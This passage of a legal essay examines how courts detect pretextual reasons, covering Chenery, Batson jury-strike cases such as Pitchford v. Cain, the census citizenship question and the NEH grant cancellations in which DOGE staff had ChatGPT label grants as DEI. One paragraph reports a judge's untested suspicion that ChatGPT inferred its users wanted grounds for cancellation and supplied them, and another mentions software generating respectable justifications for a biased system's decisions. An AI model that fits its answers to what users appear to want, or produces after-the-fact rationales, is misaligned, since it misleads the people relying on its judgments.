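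Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, found that the pattern became much weaker after the change. It disappeared for grants reported within one day and tended to be stronger the longer companies took to report. Heron and Lie (2009) estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23% of unscheduled grants made at the market price before the change, and 10% after it. Among the later grants, the estimate was 7% for those reported on time and about 20% for those reported late.

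Companies that report late may be careless or dishonest in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap. These figures also concern false dates, which are easier to detect than false reasons. But they show that many people falsified the date when they controlled it and could gain by doing so, and that far fewer did when an outsider recorded it promptly.

### True reasons that come late and false ones that come early

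A deadline for reasons is easy to enforce because a judge can check when a reason appeared without deciding whether anyone believed it. But this also means that sincere reasons can be rejected and insincere ones accepted. Suppose a manager rejected an applicant for inexperience but wrote nothing down until a complaint arrived. Under a rule like *Chenery*'s, which applies to agencies and not to private employers, he would lose even though he was telling the truth. A manager who disliked the applicant and wrote "insufficient experience" that afternoon would pass.

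It also doesn't take long to invent a reason. Zhou and Joachims's program could have attached a respectable justification to most of the racist system's decisions as soon as the system made them. A deadline prevents people from adjusting their reasons to suit later criticism, but they can still choose a defensible reason at the outset, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to do so.

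*Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) describes how agencies write their justifications with judges in mind. Congress requires a new regulation to come with only a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. But judges test regulations mainly against these statements, so agencies have expanded them to answer every objection that a court might take seriously. When the SEC made companies disclose more about buying back their own shares, it published 30 pages of rules and forms and 179 pages of justification and replies to comments. Lawyers and officials who write at that length are preparing for a judge, and the result may be a poor guide to the decision-makers' actual reasons. A court has to look behind the stated reasons to find those, which American judges rarely do.

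### The same decision with better reasons

An agency that loses under the rule can often make the same decision again, as the SEC did in *Chenery*. It reconsidered the managers' shares and reached the same result, but explained that managers have so much power during a reorganization that buying shares puts their interests in conflict with their duties. That is close to the argument the Supreme Court had refused to consider in 1943. The Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Jackson protested that only the rationale had changed, and that judicial review had become "a hopeless formality".

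The drug-rebate case has so far gone the same way. HRSA announced a revised pilot in August 2026, six months after withdrawing the first (Santiago, 2026, *Second Time's the Charm*). It now argued that the discount scheme had grown to more than $100 billion in purchases a year, and that checking each claim before paying a rebate would prevent manufacturers from giving two discounts on the same sale. It had also asked for public comments, and in its notice it responded at length to more than 2,400 of them (Husch Blackwell, 2026, *HRSA Revives 340B Rebate Model Pilot Program For 2027*). The new pilot is larger than the first, with 21 drugs from ten manufacturers (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *HRSA discloses manufacturers approved for revised 340B rebate pilot*). The hospitals sued again, but this time a judge refused to stop the pilot before its start on January 1, 2027, finding that they were unlikely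 to win (LaPointe, 2026, *Hospitals lose bid to stop HHS' 340B rebate model launch*). The hospitals plan to appeal.

HRSA may have wanted rebates first and looked for reasons afterward. Even so, the hospitals kept their upfront discounts for another year and could put their objections on record, and HRSA had to answer them in public. That seems worth something, although it's not the same as learning why HRSA wanted rebates.

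Agencies also do not always make the same decision again when a court sends a case back. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed up cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s and found that the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of them. That is far too often for sending a case back to be a mere formality. Courts had sent these cases back for many kinds of error, though, so the figure may differ where the only fault was a missing or late reason.

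Since 2015, judges in England have generally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. This saves time by avoiding pointless repeat decisions, but the judge has to predict what officials would have decided, and the officials have an interest in saying that they would have decided the same thing.

### Harmless corrections

*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the American rule is too rigid because relying on a late reason is sometimes sensible. According to the article, judges already get round the rule when it would produce a silly result, which leaves the law confused. It argues that they should openly ask whether accepting a late reason would be reasonable in the particular case, and that the Constitution does not prevent this because judges invented the rule and can change it. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* defends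 the rule, arguing that it rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers. If the rule's purpose is to make the responsible officials exercise their own judgment, a lawyer's good argument cannot replace that judgment, however honest the lawyer is.

Phillips and Moffa think the present system defeats too many sound regulations. They cite studies in which judges voted against agencies in about 36% of challenges for arbitrariness, and others in which courts overturned 31% to 46% of the decisions they reviewed. These figures cover every kind of arbitrariness, including decisions that really were unreasonable, so they do not show how often an agency lost because it had failed to write down a reason it actually had. Moffa's earlier research found no significant link between the length of an agency's explanation and a regulation's chance of surviving in court, so longer explanations do not seem to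 help much.

Phillips and Moffa would keep the rule against new reasons but let agencies use internal emails and memos to prove their original ones. In the share-buyback case, they think the SEC could easily have answered the court's criticisms from its own files, given how much time its staff had spent on the regulation. That is less certain than they suggest, because the court gave the SEC 30 days to repair the regulation and it failed to do so. The time staff spent also doesn't show that anyone considered a particular objection.

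Still, an email with a reliable date is better evidence of what officials were thinking than a statement they write for a lawsuit. But the agency would choose which emails to produce. Its lawyers could probably find a few among thousands that support almost any respectable reason, and the challengers would need to see the rest to know whether those few were typical.

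## Can similar cases show that a stated reason is not the real one?

A reason given for one decision usually commits the speaker to deciding similar cases the same way. If the manager who wrote "insufficient experience" hired someone else with two years' experience, lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, even if he wrote it sincerely. Finding such a comparison doesn't require knowing what he was thinking.

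American courts apply this test most visibly when lawyers choose a jury. The lawyers question a pool of candidates, and the judge removes anyone who cannot be fair. Each side may then remove a limited number of others without giving a reason. Prosecutors have long used these removals, called peremptory strikes, to keep Black people off juries. Until 1986, a defendant who objected had the nearly impossible task of showing that the prosecutor did this in case after case.

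In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had struck all four Black candidates, and an all-white jury had convicted a Black man of burglary. The Supreme Court held that striking jurors for their race violates the Equal Protection Clause, and it allowed defendants to prove this from a single trial. Judges follow three steps:

1. The defence points to facts that suggest a strike was based on race, such as the share of Black candidates the prosecutor removed.
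2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
3. The defence may argue that this reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it is.

The Court later applied the same rule to strikes by the defence. The second step is very easy to pass because the reason need not be "persuasive, or even plausible" (case law quoted in Morrison, *Negotiating peremptory challenges*). The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the third step, where lawyers bring in comparators.

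### Jurors side by side

In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), Texas prosecutors had struck 10 of the 11 Black jury candidates. The Supreme Court compared the candidates' answers and found that the prosecutors had kept white candidates whom they could have struck for similar reasons (DeCamp and DeCamp, 2020, *It's Still about Race*).

The mismatch was more obvious in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). Georgia prosecutors said they had struck a Black woman partly because she was divorced and, at 34, too young. Yet they had accepted a 21-year-old white juror and had not struck three divorced white candidates. The Court also had the prosecutors' notes, which marked the Black candidates by race, so it did not have to rely on the comparison alone.

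*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) concerned a district attorney, Doug Evans, who tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders. Over the six trials, Evans struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors he could have struck, including five of six at the last trial. He said he had removed one of those five, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. In Winona, the small town where the murders happened, Wright knew 34 people connected with the case, but three white candidates knew 31, 27 and 18, and Evans did not question those three individually about their connections. *Detecting Racial Bias in Jury Selection* (2021) describes one of the Black jurors Evans struck as almost indistinguishable from white jurors who served.

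*Batson's Blind Spot* (Guo, 2026) reports that Evans asked Black candidates an average of 29 questions each and seated white jurors an average of one. A prosecutor who questions only the Black candidates closely will find more to object to in their answers, and the white candidates will look different on paper only because nobody asked them the same questions. The Court overturned the conviction by 7 votes to 2.

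### The strikes in *Pitchford v. Cain*

Denning points out in *Case Summary* that the latest case involved the same prosecutor and trial judge. Terry Pitchford and Eric Bullins, both Black teenagers, held up a grocery store near Grenada, Mississippi, in 2004, and Bullins shot the white owner dead. Bullins was 16, too young for the death penalty, and received 20 years in a plea deal. Pitchford was 18, and the state sought to execute him.

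Forty Black residents reported for jury service, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row* (2026). The court excused 35, mostly because of their views on the death penalty, and Evans's office struck four of the remaining five. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) lists the reasons for the strikes: one juror had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, young, unmarried and a father. According to the dissent, the prosecutor also mentioned the first juror's history of mental problems and said that the fourth had no opinion on the death penalty.

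The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral as he heard it, then went straight to the defence's strikes. When Pitchford's lawyers raised the matter again at the end of jury selection, the judge told them their objections were already "clear in the record" and that there was no violation. Eleven white jurors and one Black juror convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death. Mississippi's Supreme Court then held that he had waived the argument that the reasons were pretexts, because his lawyers had not made it at trial.

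On May 28, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 5 to 4. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the judge had skipped the third step, because he neither gave the defence a proper chance to rebut the prosecutor's reasons nor decided whether they were the real ones. Mississippi argued that the defence lawyers had preserved a *Batson* objection but not an argument about pretext. Kavanaugh replied that this "slices *Batson* way too thin", because pretext was the only issue left once the prosecutor had given his reasons.

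Justice Gorsuch, writing for the four dissenters, relied mainly on a 1996 statute that limits when federal courts may overturn state convictions. On his reading, Pitchford had to show that no fair-minded judge could have found a waiver. States may make their own rules about when a defendant must raise an argument. At jury selection, Pitchford's lawyers had argued only from the number of strikes, and they first mentioned comparable white jurors in one sentence of a post-trial motion. Gorsuch doubted that the judge had silenced the lawyers, because they interrupted him freely elsewhere, and one of them later said that she had "failed to challenge the prosecution's reasons as pretextual at trial".

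That admission is awkward for the majority. But neither opinion settles whether the prosecutor's stated reasons were the real ones. The majority sent the case back for further proceedings, 20 years after the trial.

### How to check the reasons

To carry out the third step, a judge would first list every white candidate whom the prosecutor could have struck but did not. This list may be longer than the list of white jurors who served, because the defence may have removed some of the candidates afterwards. The judge would then consider each of the prosecutor's stated reasons in turn.

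- **Lateness.** Did any of these white candidates also come back late? If so, 15 minutes was not enough by itself to make the prosecutor remove someone. He could answer that the Black juror's mental health also counted, and then the judge would have to look for white candidates with a similar history.
- **A brother's conviction.** This is the easiest reason to test because it is a single fact, and candidates usually have to disclose it. If the prosecutor kept a white candidate whose brother had a conviction for assault, that would count heavily against him. A cousin's conviction for fraud would mean much less. If he had struck white candidates with violent brothers too, the reason would look genuine.
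- **Resemblance to the defendant.** Few people will match the fourth juror on age, marriage, children and opinion of the death penalty all at once. The judge can still check each trait separately. If several white jurors with no opinion on the death penalty served, that trait probably did not matter much.

Lawyers choose juries quickly and may forget an answer, so one mismatch may be an oversight, but several that all favour white candidates are harder to excuse. Pitchford claimed in his motion that white jurors with the same "familial, living, social or marital circumstances" had stayed, and two dissenting justices in Mississippi agreed that the stated reasons were pretexts.

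With enough trials, researchers can make the comparison statistically. Journalists at APM Reports collected records of 89 trials in Evans's district. DeCamp and DeCamp used them to match Black candidates with white ones who had similar backgrounds and gave similar answers. Among 2,542 candidates, the prosecution was 4.51 times as likely to strike Black candidates as white ones, while the defence was 4.21 times as likely to strike white candidates as Black ones.

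Guo analysed 2,282 candidates from the same records, adjusting for 120 factors, and still found a gap of 37 percentage points in how often prosecutors struck Black and white candidates. Having a relative or friend accused of a crime was one of the two factors most strongly associated with a wider gap. The prosecutor gave a similar reason for striking two candidates in Pitchford's case. The association suggests that prosecutors in the district gave such connections more weight when the candidate was Black, which makes the reason more suspicious but can't show what decided those two strikes. Both analyses can adjust only for recorded factors, and a prosecutor may react to things that never reach a transcript.

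### Experiments with the juror's race switched

Experimenters can make a perfect comparator by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same, as researchers now do with questions to language models. The psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton used this method to study jury selection. They asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor with one strike left in the trial of a Black man for robbery and assault. As Sommers (2007) explains in *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology*, one of the two remaining candidates was a journalist who had written about police misconduct. The other was sceptical about statistics, which was a problem because the case depended on DNA evidence. Half the participants read that the journalist was Black and the other candidate white, and for the rest the races were swapped.

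Morrison reports that participants were more likely to strike a prospective juror when he was Black. They struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white, and the sceptic 47% of the time when he was Black and 23% when he was white. Yet 96% gave either the journalist's knowledge of police misconduct or the sceptic's doubts about statistics as their main reason. Participants said the journalist's views of the police mattered most when he was Black, but they gave more weight to the sceptic's views on science when the sceptic was Black.

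Like the coffee-spill experiment, this one identifies a cause across groups but not in individuals. If 53% would have struck the journalist regardless of his race, then about two-thirds of the people who struck him when he was Black may have given their true reason. Nobody can tell which ones, and that is a serious difficulty for a court that has to rule on one strike by one prosecutor.

Telling people to ignore a factor may not remove the bias. In *Bias in jury selection*, Norton, Sommers and Brauner (2007) found the same pattern with gender. Participants struck women more often than men and gave reasons unrelated to gender. When the researchers told them not to consider gender, the bias remained and the justifications became more elaborate.

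### Why an honest prosecutor is hard to catch

Comparison works as well against a sincere prosecutor as against a liar, because it depends on what he did with similar people. But *Batson* requires the defence to prove purposeful discrimination, and a prosecutor who believes his own explanation is unaware of any such purpose. He will also seem honest, so a judge who watches him for signs of lying will probably believe him. Sommers observes that people's denials of racial bias are often heartfelt, which makes them nearly useless as evidence.

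Justice Marshall warned in *Batson* that a prosecutor's unconscious racism might lead him to find a Black juror "sullen" or "distant" when he would not have thought so of a white juror who behaved identically. The judge might share the same bias and accept the description. Comparing jurors in the transcript would not expose the bias, because nobody recorded that the white juror looked sullen too.

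Not all of this is self-deception. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who admitted that "pretext is the name of the game here". She also describes David Baldus's study of 317 capital trials in Philadelphia, which concluded that lawyers on both sides regarded race and sex discrimination as a necessary way to protect their clients. The American Judges Association's *What Did Batson Accomplish?* (2020) summarizes a five-year field study of federal prosecutors, which found that *Batson* had made race central to how they choose jurors, partly because they care about how their strikes look in court.

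### How often objections succeed

Very few *Batson* objections succeed on appeal. The Berkeley Law Death Penalty Clinic's *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020) reports that California's Supreme Court reviewed 142 cases in 30 years and found a violation in three. The state's lower appeal courts found error in 18 of 683 decisions between 2006 and 2018. Pollitt and Warren's *Thirty Years of Disappointment* (2016) reports that North Carolina's appeal courts found no violation in 114 cases where the prosecutor had given any reason for striking a minority juror. One North Carolina defendant won because the prosecutor had forgotten to give a reason for two of the strikes.

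Low success rates don't by themselves prove that courts are missing discrimination, since many objections may be weak and trial judges may have dealt with the strong ones. But in 173 North Carolina capital cases, prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black jurors and 25.7% of other eligible jurors. The state's appeal courts were also able to compare jurors, and did so when they upheld two findings that Black defendants had discriminated by striking white jurors. California's Supreme Court had never used such a comparison to expose discrimination when the Berkeley clinic wrote its report.

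Federal courts do somewhat better. *Race Based Peremptory Challenges* found that 79% of defendants who raised the issue in federal appeals lost. The Berkeley clinic found that the Ninth Circuit granted relief in 15% of the California cases it reviewed, although federal law requires it to defer to state courts. *Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations* argues that scholars have been too pessimistic, because *Batson* claims do well on appeal compared with other claims of discrimination. But they may compare well mainly because the other claims do so poorly.

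Prosecutors also know which reasons courts accept. In a 1996 passage that the New Jersey Courts reproduce, an Illinois appeal court called the process a "charade" and joked that new prosecutors surely received a manual of "Handy Race-Neutral Explanations". The Berkeley clinic later obtained training manuals from California district attorneys with long lists of stock reasons that courts had approved.

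### Dropping the question of intent

By 2013, Washington's appeal courts had heard more than 40 *Batson* cases and had never reversed a conviction because a trial judge had wrongly rejected an objection. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court replaced the *Batson* test with General Rule 37, which requires a judge to refuse a strike if an objective observer who knows about unconscious bias "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it. The judge need not find that anyone meant to discriminate.

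The rule also presumes that certain reasons are invalid because lawyers have often used them to exclude minorities. These include distrusting the police, being close to someone with a criminal conviction, and having a child outside marriage. They cover much of what the prosecutor said about three of Pitchford's jurors. A lawyer who says a juror was inattentive or had a bad attitude needs corroboration from the judge or the other side. In *WSR 18-09-035* (2018), the Washington Supreme Court order that adopted the rule, Justice Barbara Madsen objected to these lists as "both overinclusive and underinclusive".

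The Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Bell* (2025) shows how much the new standard changes. A prosecutor struck juror 39, one of two people of colour likely to serve, after he told a defence lawyer, "I wasn't paying attention. I lost track." She had not struck two or three other jurors who also asked to hear a question again, but she had struck juror 31, who appeared to be white, for the same lapse. Under *Batson*, that earlier strike might well have been enough to uphold the strike of juror 39, which the trial judge allowed. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because an observer could still have seen race as a factor.

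Juror 39 may have been inattentive, and the prosecutor may have struck him for that reason, but the court did not have to decide. Under General Rule 37, as under the rule against late reasons in *Chenery*, some true explanations will fail because telling them from false ones is too difficult. This does little harm if the judge refuses the strike at once, since the prosecutor loses one strike. It does much more harm if an appeal court steps in years later and the case has to be tried again.

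California followed in 2020 with *Assembly Bill No. 3070*, which also covers gender, religion and sexual orientation. *New Law Redefines Peremptory Challenge Procedures* (Appellate Defenders, Inc., 2023) explains that the bill's drafters had concluded the old procedure was ineffective because it ignored unconscious bias. The law has applied to criminal trials since 2022 and to civil ones since January 2026. It is slightly less strict than Washington's, because the judge must find a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person *would* see race or another protected trait as a factor.

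Evidence on the Washington rule's results is still limited. In a student thesis, Mestre (2023) compared juries in King County, which includes Seattle, before and after the rule. In trials of minority defendants, the minority share of juries rose by 13.83 percentage points. These defendants' conviction rate fell by 9.5 points, but that was only about one point more than the fall in Maricopa County, Arizona, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pandemic disrupted trials during these years, and Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in 2022, the last year of the data, so the rule's effect is hard to isolate.

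Justice Mary Yu, who agreed with the result in *Bell*, called the evidence on jury diversity mixed and wanted Washington to abolish peremptory strikes as well. She doubted that appeal judges reading a transcript could detect bias better than a judge in the room. Justice Sheryl Gordon McCloud replied that defendants need these strikes to protect themselves from biased jurors, and that the rule deserved more time.

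### Reasons without a comparator

No two jurors are alike in every respect, so a court that demands an exact match will never find one. For that reason, the Supreme Court refused to require an identical white juror in *Miller-El*. But someone still has to decide which differences matter, and a judge who is inclined to believe the prosecutor can nearly always find one that seems to. In *Bell*, for example, the trial judge could have distinguished a juror who admits that he wasn't listening from one who only asks to hear a question again.

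A careful speaker can make the match even harder by giving several reasons at once. If a prosecutor says only that a juror's brother has a conviction, she can be compared with other jurors whose brothers have convictions. If the prosecutor adds that she is young and hesitated about the death penalty, the description may fit only one person in the room. Zhou and Joachims's program could justify most of a racist system's decisions using no more than three facts. The prosecutor can also cite a look or a tone of voice that nobody recorded. Justice Alito agreed with the result in *Flowers* but called the case "likely one of a kind", and few defendants will have strikes from six trials to point to.

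A mismatch between similar cases can show that inexperience alone did not determine the manager's decision, but it does not identify the real reason. That may have been the applicant's accent, his age, or a salary demand that the manager was too polite to mention. In employment cases, courts therefore look for other signs of pretext, such as an explanation that keeps changing.

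## What can the record behind a decision reveal?

When a rejected applicant sues a private employer, the employer must normally hand over relevant emails, and its managers must answer questions under oath. American courts give government officials more protection. They start by assuming that officials acted properly and for the reasons they gave (the "presumption of regularity"), and they rarely let anyone question an official about how he made up his mind.

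In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. Their lawyers questioned him at length about how closely he had studied the file and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should never have allowed this. It reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. The experiments on self-knowledge suggest another argument for the rule, which is that an official who answers such questions years later may be reconstructing his reasons.

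*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) describes when a court may look further. Congress had barred federal money for roads through public parks if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis without explaining why there was no such alternative, and in court the government relied on sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that a judge could examine everything Volpe had before him when he made the decision. If those documents did not explain it, the judge could question the officials. But if officials wrote findings at the time of a decision, challengers must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the officials can be questioned.

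An official who writes down a respectable reason is harder to question than one who writes nothing. The agency also compiles the file that the court reads, so challengers may need evidence of bad faith to get the documents that would prove it. They often have to hope for an obvious gap in the file or a mistake by the government.

### The census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were US citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Several states and civil-rights groups sued, fearing that immigrant households would not respond. Three months after the announcement, Ross added a memo to the file in which he admitted that he had been considering the question since soon after he took office, and that his department had asked whether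 the Justice Department would make the request.

The trial judge then ordered the government to produce more documents and allowed lawyers to question officials, though the Supreme Court stopped them from questioning Ross himself. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court pieced together what had happened:

- **Early 2017.** Ross began taking steps towards a citizenship question about a week after he became Secretary. Nothing in the file linked this to voting rights.
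- **May 2017.** Ross complained in an email that nobody had acted on his "months old request".
- **Mid-2017.** His policy director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office to ask for the data. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither made the request.
- **Autumn 2017.** The Justice Department's civil-rights staff became willing to ask only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General directly.
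- **December 2017.** The Justice Department sent its request, which drew on material from Ross's own staff. It later declined to meet census officials who wanted to discuss other ways of supplying the data.

By five votes to four, the Court concluded that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". It had also held, with a different majority, that the evidence before Ross was enough to support asking the question. He had a reason that could justify the question, but the Court did not believe it was the reason he acted on. Chief Justice Roberts added that officials are allowed to arrive with a policy in mind, look for support in other departments and have further reasons that they don't mention. The Court rejected the explanation because of the whole sequence of events rather than any one email. It never decided what Ross's real reason was, and the government dropped the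 question that July as the deadline for printing the forms passed.

Justice Thomas, writing for three of the dissenters, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought a judge who already distrusted an administration could arrange the facts into an "eye-catching conspiracy web", and that opponents of many other policies would now challenge them in the same way. Justice Alito argued separately that the courts should not have reviewed the decision at all.

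Thomas's worry about selection is fair, since anyone who searches thousands of emails for suspicious ones will find some. But it is harder to distort the order of events by choosing emails selectively. Ross wanted the question months before anyone proposed the voting-rights reason, so that reason cannot be why he first wanted it. It could still have persuaded him to go through with it, and the emails are less conclusive on that point.

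### Signs of pretext in employment cases

Employment lawyers had been making arguments of this kind for decades. Their framework comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), in which an aircraft manufacturer refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil-rights activist, after he took part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. Green first had to show that he belonged to a protected group, was qualified, and was turned down for a job that stayed open. The company then had to give a lawful reason, and it cited the protest. Green could answer that this reason was a pretext, for instance by showing that the company had kept white workers who did comparable things. He eventually lost the case. Besides this kind of unequal treatment, courts look for four main signs of pretext.

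Most directly, the record can show that the stated facts are false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, aged 57, for failing to record when his staff were late or absent. Reeves testified that the time clock often failed, and that on those days he checked who was at their workstations and entered the times by hand. He also testified that the manager behind his dismissal had told him he was "too damn old" for the job. The Supreme Court restored a jury's verdict in his favour, holding that jurors who find an employer's explanation false may infer that the employer was covering up discrimination.

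An honest employer can also get the facts wrong. A manager may believe a lying witness and dismiss someone for a theft that never happened. Many federal courts therefore ask whether the employer honestly believed the reason it gave, and some also require that it relied on particular facts. This test protects people who make mistakes, but it also protects a manager who rejected an applicant because of age and sincerely remembers the reason as inexperience.

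Explanations that change are suspicious too. Suppose the manager writes "insufficient experience" on the form, tells an investigator that the applicant communicated poorly, and testifies that the firm had frozen hiring. At least one of these accounts is incomplete, and if the firm hired somebody the next week, the last is false. But a decision can have several reasons, and the manager may have started with the most polite one. In other cases, different people may have answered for the firm without consulting one another. People also reconstruct their reasons each time someone asks, so an honest witness may well be less consistent than one who has rehearsed.

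Courts also notice when a decision-maker skips the usual procedure. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a zoning case, the Supreme Court listed such departures among the signs of a discriminatory purpose. If a firm normally has three people score every applicant, but a manager rejects one who was never scored, low scores cannot have been the reason. But if the firm's managers often skip the scoring, for instance whenever they are busy, skipping it in this case means little.

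Finally, a dismissal soon after a complaint suggests retaliation, but the employer may have been planning it already. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a supervisor said she was thinking of transferring an employee the day before the school district received the employee's lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that going ahead with the transfer was no evidence that the lawsuit had caused it. An employer's best defence is a record of the plan made at the time, though an honest employer may not have one.

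Proving that someone lied about the reason for a decision doesn't establish the real reason. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the reasons a halfway house gave for dismissing a Black supervisor, but he was not persuaded that the real reason was race, since it might have been personal dislike. The Supreme Court held that he could rule for the employer. People lie to hide favouritism, grudges and embarrassment as well as discrimination, and the signs of pretext are much the same in each case.

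### The cancelled humanities grants

The plaintiffs in a case about 1,400 cancelled government grants, worth more than $100 million, obtained unusually complete records, including the questions officials had asked a chatbot. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature and philosophy, cancelled the grants in April 2025. In one version of its letter, NEH told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it failed to comply with its own terms, and that NEH was redirecting money to further the President's agenda. The letter did not mention diversity, and it carried the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman.

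Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant-holders sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, her May 7 ruling, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) of the federal court in Manhattan describes how the evidence came out. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen the grants. McMahon cited the census case and ordered a fuller record. She also overruled the government's objections to questioning the officials involved, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

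The record shows that the process began with executive orders in which President Trump told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each grant awarded since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or "N/A", for no connection. On March 12, 2025, NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created that January to cut spending. Neither man had any experience in the humanities or in running grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

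Fox then went back to the grants the staff had marked "N/A". He put each short description into ChatGPT with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

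ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also returned "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work celebrated the culture of the period, and for a plan to digitize old books with movable flaps, because that promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". A discussion series on Chinese American veterans got a "Yes", while a reading programme for veterans in West Texas got a "No" because it "focuses on veterans". Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. He sent the lists to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales.

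McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it. The wording of the prompt may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any project about history or culture relates "at all" to diversity. Rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

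The emails showed who was in charge. On April 1, McDonald wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected this advice. Fox sent the letters himself, from an address outside NEH, and someone at DOGE apparently typed McDonald's signature. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, partly because of the April 1 email and partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived.

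But not every email was reliable. On March 31, Fox told McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House or the budget office, and that the line was a tactic to hurry McDonald along. A record made at the time shows what someone wrote, which may be a bluff, and here the later testimony was the better evidence.

### What the court decided

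The government conceded that it had ended grants because of "their perceived relation to DEI" and argued that this was lawful. McMahon ruled against it on three grounds, none of which was that the letters were pretexts. The government had violated the First Amendment by punishing grant-holders for viewpoints it disliked and for their perceived association with the Biden administration. It had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to end. DOGE had also acted beyond its powers, because Congress had given it no authority over NEH's grants. McMahon left open whether the cancellations were also arbitrary under the statute that governs agency decisions, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim.

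The government argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in another court. McMahon replied that the plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution, not on their contracts. The government also argued that it need not pay for speech it doesn't want to support, and she replied that Congress had told NEH to fund work on the country's diversity. Finally, the government said that it was rewarding merit and cutting waste. She found no evidence that DOGE, which had not read the applications, had compared the merit of any projects.

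The government's lawyers also suggested that any bias in the classifications was ChatGPT's and not the government's. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". Fox had chosen the tool and written the prompt. He called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with a rationale. He had also defended the results under oath. When asked why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an atrocity against Black people after the Civil War, counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." People seldom invent a reason that damages their own side, so this admission deserves more weight than most explanations given after a lawsuit begins.

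It is less clear how much the rationales affected which grants were cancelled. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. But the lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so hundreds were cancelled without that label. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. If DOGE meant to cancel nearly everything, many of ChatGPT's rationales were justifications for decisions DOGE would have made anyway. Cavanaugh's testimony suggests that the rationales did matter, since he agreed that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep. The uncertainty did not affect the ruling, because McMahon held that cancelling grants for being "Biden grants" was also unconstitutional.

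McMahon declared the cancellations void and permanently barred the government from enforcing them, though she did not order it to pay out the money immediately. According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, NEH had begun restoring the grants by the end of June. The ruling covered only the cancelled grants, because she had earlier dismissed the plaintiffs' claims over closed programmes and staff cuts.

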